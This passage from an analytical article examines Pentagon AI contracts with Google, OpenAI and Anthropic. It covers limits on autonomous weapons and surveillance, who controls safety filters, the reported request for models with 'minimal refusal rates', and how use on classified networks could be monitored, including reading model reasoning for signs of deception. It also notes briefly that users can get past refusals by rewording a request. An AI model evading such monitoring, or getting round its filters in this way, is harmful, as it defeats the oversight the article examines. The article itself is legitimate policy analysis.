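OpenAI published parts of its own agreement in February and March. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes a clause under which the company's system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons". "Will not" states an obligation, unlike the "should not" in Google's agreement. But the ban applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Neither American law nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon, so the clause may forbid very little.

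OpenAI's terms on surveillance are stronger than Google's. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from commercial brokers. Nobody had formally signed the change when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it on 3 March. Bullock sees the ban as some contractual guarantee, which Google's deal lacks. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could weaken the ban, because the Pentagon might describe information on Americans as a by-product of another task.

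OpenAI also says that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood when it was signed. If so, the revision of Directive 3000.09 that President Trump ordered in June couldn't loosen OpenAI's limits. No similar provision is publicly known for Google, so "lawful" in its contract presumably means whatever is lawful at the time of use.

The largest difference may be who runs the software. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", meaning its filters and monitoring programs, and that its models run only in the cloud, with cleared OpenAI staff involved. In a longer paper, Tillipman (2026) argues that this control may restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the written limits Anthropic wanted. It's unclear whether OpenAI or the Pentagon would prevail if OpenAI's filters blocked a lawful request. In his January strategy,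 Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the power to enforce those bans itself. The table compares the three sets of terms.

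| | Google, as reported | OpenAI, as published | Anthropic, as sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not", without appropriate oversight; mentions target selection | "Will not", where law or policy requires human control | Ban on fully autonomous weapons |
| Domestic surveillance | "Should not", if the surveillance is mass surveillance | "Shall not", if intentional | Ban on mass surveillance |
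| Control of safety filters | Google adjusts them at the government's request | OpenAI keeps full discretion | Not reported in detail |
| Who interprets the limits | The government, in practice | The government, though OpenAI runs its own checks | Anthropic |

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that Google's agreement looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. That is right for surveillance and filters but less clear for weapons, because Google's clause mentions target selection and doesn't depend on what Pentagon policy requires. Bullock also cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that other parts could undermine the assurances. The Intercept (2026) made the same complaint in March, calling the contract itself "the only proof that matters".

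None of these terms would stop an officer from asking a model to draft a list of buildings to bomb. Even Anthropic's bans concerned weapons that act without a person, and Central Command reportedly used Claude to identify targets while Anthropic was fighting to keep those bans. If Google adopted its competitors' wording, it would do little to reduce the risk of a misleading summary in a target folder.

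### What the contract records show

The records The Intercept obtained describe a closer relationship than a plain sale of software. The July 2025 agreements allowed the Pentagon to give the companies test datasets built around military uses and to brief them on missions and threats. Google was to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and run seminars on deploying it responsibly. All four companies were also to forecast the risks of their own models.

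Google may therefore know a fair amount about what the Pentagon hoped to do with Gemini. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. It is, but the companies also know the models best. The Pentagon could use their forecasts and still pay someone else to test them.

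OpenAI's contract for classified work includes a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents on Google or xAI, but the government had not yet released Google's classified deal, which may contain one.

#### "Minimal refusal rates"

One document suggests that the Pentagon wanted its suppliers to provide models that rarely refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract version, numbered P00003, that defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, indicates that the company accepted a version with that number.

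An OpenAI spokesperson said that the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the final contract left it out. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then within hours told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised the correct one but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase isn't in any active contract with OpenAI.

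OpenAI's denial may well be true, since officials do sometimes release the wrong file. But the company's explanation also confirms that the Pentagon asked for such a model. OpenAI's later contract for classified work has a section with the same heading, and the government blacked out all of its text, so outsiders can't check what replaced the phrase. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives readers a reason to check its account against the documents it published.)

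The records don't show that the Pentagon made the same request to Google, but it probably wanted fewer refusals from Google in April, as it had from OpenAI in February. The reported clause on filters could give it much of what it wanted.

Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also have a more innocent meaning, since an intelligence analyst can't use a model that refuses to translate an intercepted threat. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise drone strikes, so a military that wants such help needs a different version. Refusals are also a weak protection, since a user can often reword the request. They would not protect the families in the warehouse, because nothing in a request to summarise 30 reports would prompt a model to refuse.

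### What can Google see on an isolated network?

When an ordinary business uses Gemini through an API, its requests travel to Google's computers, where Google can scan them for misuse. A commander's questions about a secret mission can't leave the classified network, so Turner guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's computing centre, with no connection back to the company. Google's managers reassured staff that the deal was "only API access", which Turner calls misleading because it suggests that Google supervises the requests.

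Turner's guess is plausible. According to EconoTimes, Google said in May 2025 that the Pentagon had authorised its "air-gapped" equipment, which has no link to outside networks, for secret data, and that customers could use Gemini on it. Google would know which version of Gemini it had delivered and perhaps how much computing capacity the customer had, but not whether an analyst used the model to write a leave request or a target description.

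Secrecy doesn't make this unavoidable, though. If OpenAI's description of its own deal is accurate, it has monitoring programs and staff with security clearances involved. Google could have asked for the same. Google's staff may have such access under parts of the contract that remain secret, but then Google could have said so in general terms when its employees complained.

Google could also run the test with planted reports about civilians before it delivers the model, and publish how many of the reports Gemini's summaries leave out.

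The Pentagon could also log each request, the documents the software retrieved and the answer, and let cleared outsiders examine a sample. Suppose it had done this for the 13,000 targets in Iran, and reviewers reread the full file of reports on 130 of them, at an hour per file. If one file in ten contained a report about civilians and the model left out 3 per cent of those reports, as in the earlier invented example, the reviewers would have about a one-in-three chance of finding any omission. Reviewing 1,300 files would raise the chance to 98 per cent and take one person about eight months, which is little work for a war on this scale.

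Logs could also help reveal whether a model is deceiving its users. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of deception. Turner worries that nobody trained to do this will be watching Gemini on a classified network. The military could train its own people, but Turner doesn't expect it to by default.

Before the deal, Turner wrote a 25-page framework of contract terms and oversight that Google could have offered the Pentagon. It would have let Google supply missile defence, for example, but not autonomous targeting without human control. A seven-member body under the chief scientist would have reviewed contracts and could have delayed one by up to ten days. If Google's leaders overrode the body, a yearly report would have disclosed this to the company's AI staff. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Turner to have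 two senior policy employees assess the framework. Turner says they never did. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have refused the terms, in which case Google would have had to give up the deal.

### The dispute inside Google

The employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai on 27 April asked Google to reject all classified work. They argued that this was "the only way to guarantee" that Google didn't become associated with harms such as lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to the Washington Post report carried by News India Times as *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. One organiser told reporters that classified workloads are "by definition opaque", according to The News. More than 20 of the signatories were directors or vice presidents. About a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation, according to The Next Web's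 *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*.

The employees were right that Google can't rule out uses it can't see, but refusing classified work wouldn't fully rule them out either. Pentagon staff can copy Gemini's output from unclassified systems onto a secret network. Google had also just released Gemma 4, a smaller model that anyone can download and run, and the Pentagon could install it on a secret network without asking Google. Refusal would still have kept Google's best models off those networks. Turner thought the letter drew the line in the wrong place but signed it because that seemed better than no line.

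Kent Walker, the president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote in a memo to staff the day after the signing that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). The company also told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. The best argument for Walker's position is that if Google stays out, the Pentagon will use another company's model, possibly a worse one, and Google will have no influence over how it is used. The strength of that argument depends on what Google does with its influence, and the reported clauses contain little sign of it.

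An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google had never clearly told staff about the negotiations or the contract. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, compared with roughly 4,000 on the petition against Project Maven in 2018.

#### The drone contest

Earlier in the year, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop software that turns a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a swarm of drones. It had advanced in the contest before telling the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing. Its official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

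Google withdrew from the contest more than ten weeks before the classified deal, so it wasn't responding to the staff letter or trying to soften the news of the deal. The Next Web's headline put the withdrawal on the same day as the deal, but that was the day Bloomberg reported it.

The episode is evidence that Google's internal review can stop a project. That was possible because the contest had a stated purpose that reviewers could judge in advance. With a contract for "any lawful government purpose", they have no particular use to judge. According to EconoTimes, Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use policies. Google may do so in good faith, but for this contract reviewers could only have assessed the customer and the wording.

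#### The departures

René Mayrhofer, the director of security for Android, resigned in June. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) quotes Mayrhofer as calling the decision "unavoidable". Mayrhofer objected most to the military deals, but the farewell note also criticised Google for dropping its carbon neutrality goal, according to Business Today (2026). Turner's essay followed in the summer. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had left by early August, but Turner notes that no public information links Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

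Two more DeepMind researchers left in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight wasn't sufficient for responsible use in classified settings. Sofia Liguori's last day was 20 October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori had stopped working the day after the April announcement, using sick leave and holiday, and also objected to Google's contract with Israel. The BBC reported that other employees had left or were preparing to leave, but didn't give a number.

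These people had no access to the classified work, so their resignations aren't evidence of how the Pentagon uses Gemini. They are better evidence about Google's internal oversight, which Turner in particular saw firsthand. But Turner is a disappointed campaigner, and Google's managers might describe the same events differently.

Staff pressure had some effect before the signing. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because its researchers had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. In May, DeepMind's British staff began trying to form what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). A union could bargain for the right to know about such contracts, but it couldn't see classified work either.

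### The Pentagon's case against supplier control

The Pentagon argues that an elected government should decide how the military uses its tools, rather than a company with no democratic mandate. A company also lacks the secret intelligence needed to judge whether a strike is lawful, and soldiers might die if it switched off a model during an operation. Even Khlaaf, who distrusts the Pentagon's aims, told The Intercept it was worrying that private companies make decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations".

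This is a strong argument against letting Google veto a particular strike. It is weaker against limits that both sides accept before signing, because the Pentagon can read them and buy elsewhere if it objects. It is weaker still against inspection, since a cleared auditor would not interfere with operations by reading logs a month later. Congress is also part of the elected government, and according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint in July, it has not seen the contracts.

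Tillipman objects to both sides' reliance on contracts. A contract binds only its signatories, who can change it in private, whereas a statute would bind every supplier and every future defense secretary. Competition also weakens any limit one company negotiates. Altman told OpenAI's staff to expect at least one rival, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon "whatever you want".

### Who else could check?

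#### Courts and records requests

Courts are unlikely to examine Gemini's role in a strike. Only Google or the government could sue over the contract, and neither has much reason to. American law bars most claims for damages from combat, so relatives of people killed abroad rarely get to see evidence. The government can also ask judges to keep state secrets out of a case.

Lawsuits about other matters have revealed more. The sworn statement linking Grok to 2,000 strikes became public because a civil rights group had sued xAI over gas turbines. But nobody can plan oversight around chance disclosures like this, and the government chose what to include in the statement.

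Journalists can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, as The Intercept did, but the government may withhold classified material and trade secrets. Even the complete contract would show only what Google and the Pentagon agreed to. Evidence of how analysts used Gemini would be in logs and target folders, which the government is very unlikely to release while they are still sensitive.

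#### Inspectors general

The Pentagon's inspector general, who audits the department from within, is in a much better position to check because the office's staff can read classified files and interview officers. They could pull the folder for a warehouse, compare the summary with the 30 reports, and ask whether anyone had opened them. The defense secretary can block an inquiry on national security grounds but must explain the decision to Congress.

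The president can dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025. Their audits tend to take many months, and they can recommend changes but can't order a commander to make them. Still, the Pentagon inspector general's office could do the kind of log review described above without Google's cooperation.

#### Congress

The armed services and intelligence committees can demand secret briefings, and Congress can refuse to fund a system until the Pentagon answers. Warren took the less forceful step of writing to Hegseth. In the letter of 6 July, she asked for the full text of all eight companies' agreements and an explanation of any differences between them. She also asked whether the department uses AI at any stage of target selection, which tools it uses, and how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models.

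Warren asked for answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible. She complained in the letter that the department had given no details of the contracts after earlier requests, including one from March. If Hegseth replied, his reply doesn't seem to have made Google's terms public, because EconoTimes was still relying on The Information's account of them in late October.

A letter from one senator has no legal force, and Warren's party was in the minority. Committee chairs can call hearings and issue subpoenas, but even they might see the contracts only in secret session, because the Pentagon can classify the terms and Google can claim commercial confidentiality.

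Warren's question about how the department validates "the accuracy of targeting information generated by AI" doesn't depend on the contracts. A committee could find out in one hearing whether the Pentagon has tested Gemini for this work. If it has, the Pentagon could publish the method and the error rates without naming any targets.
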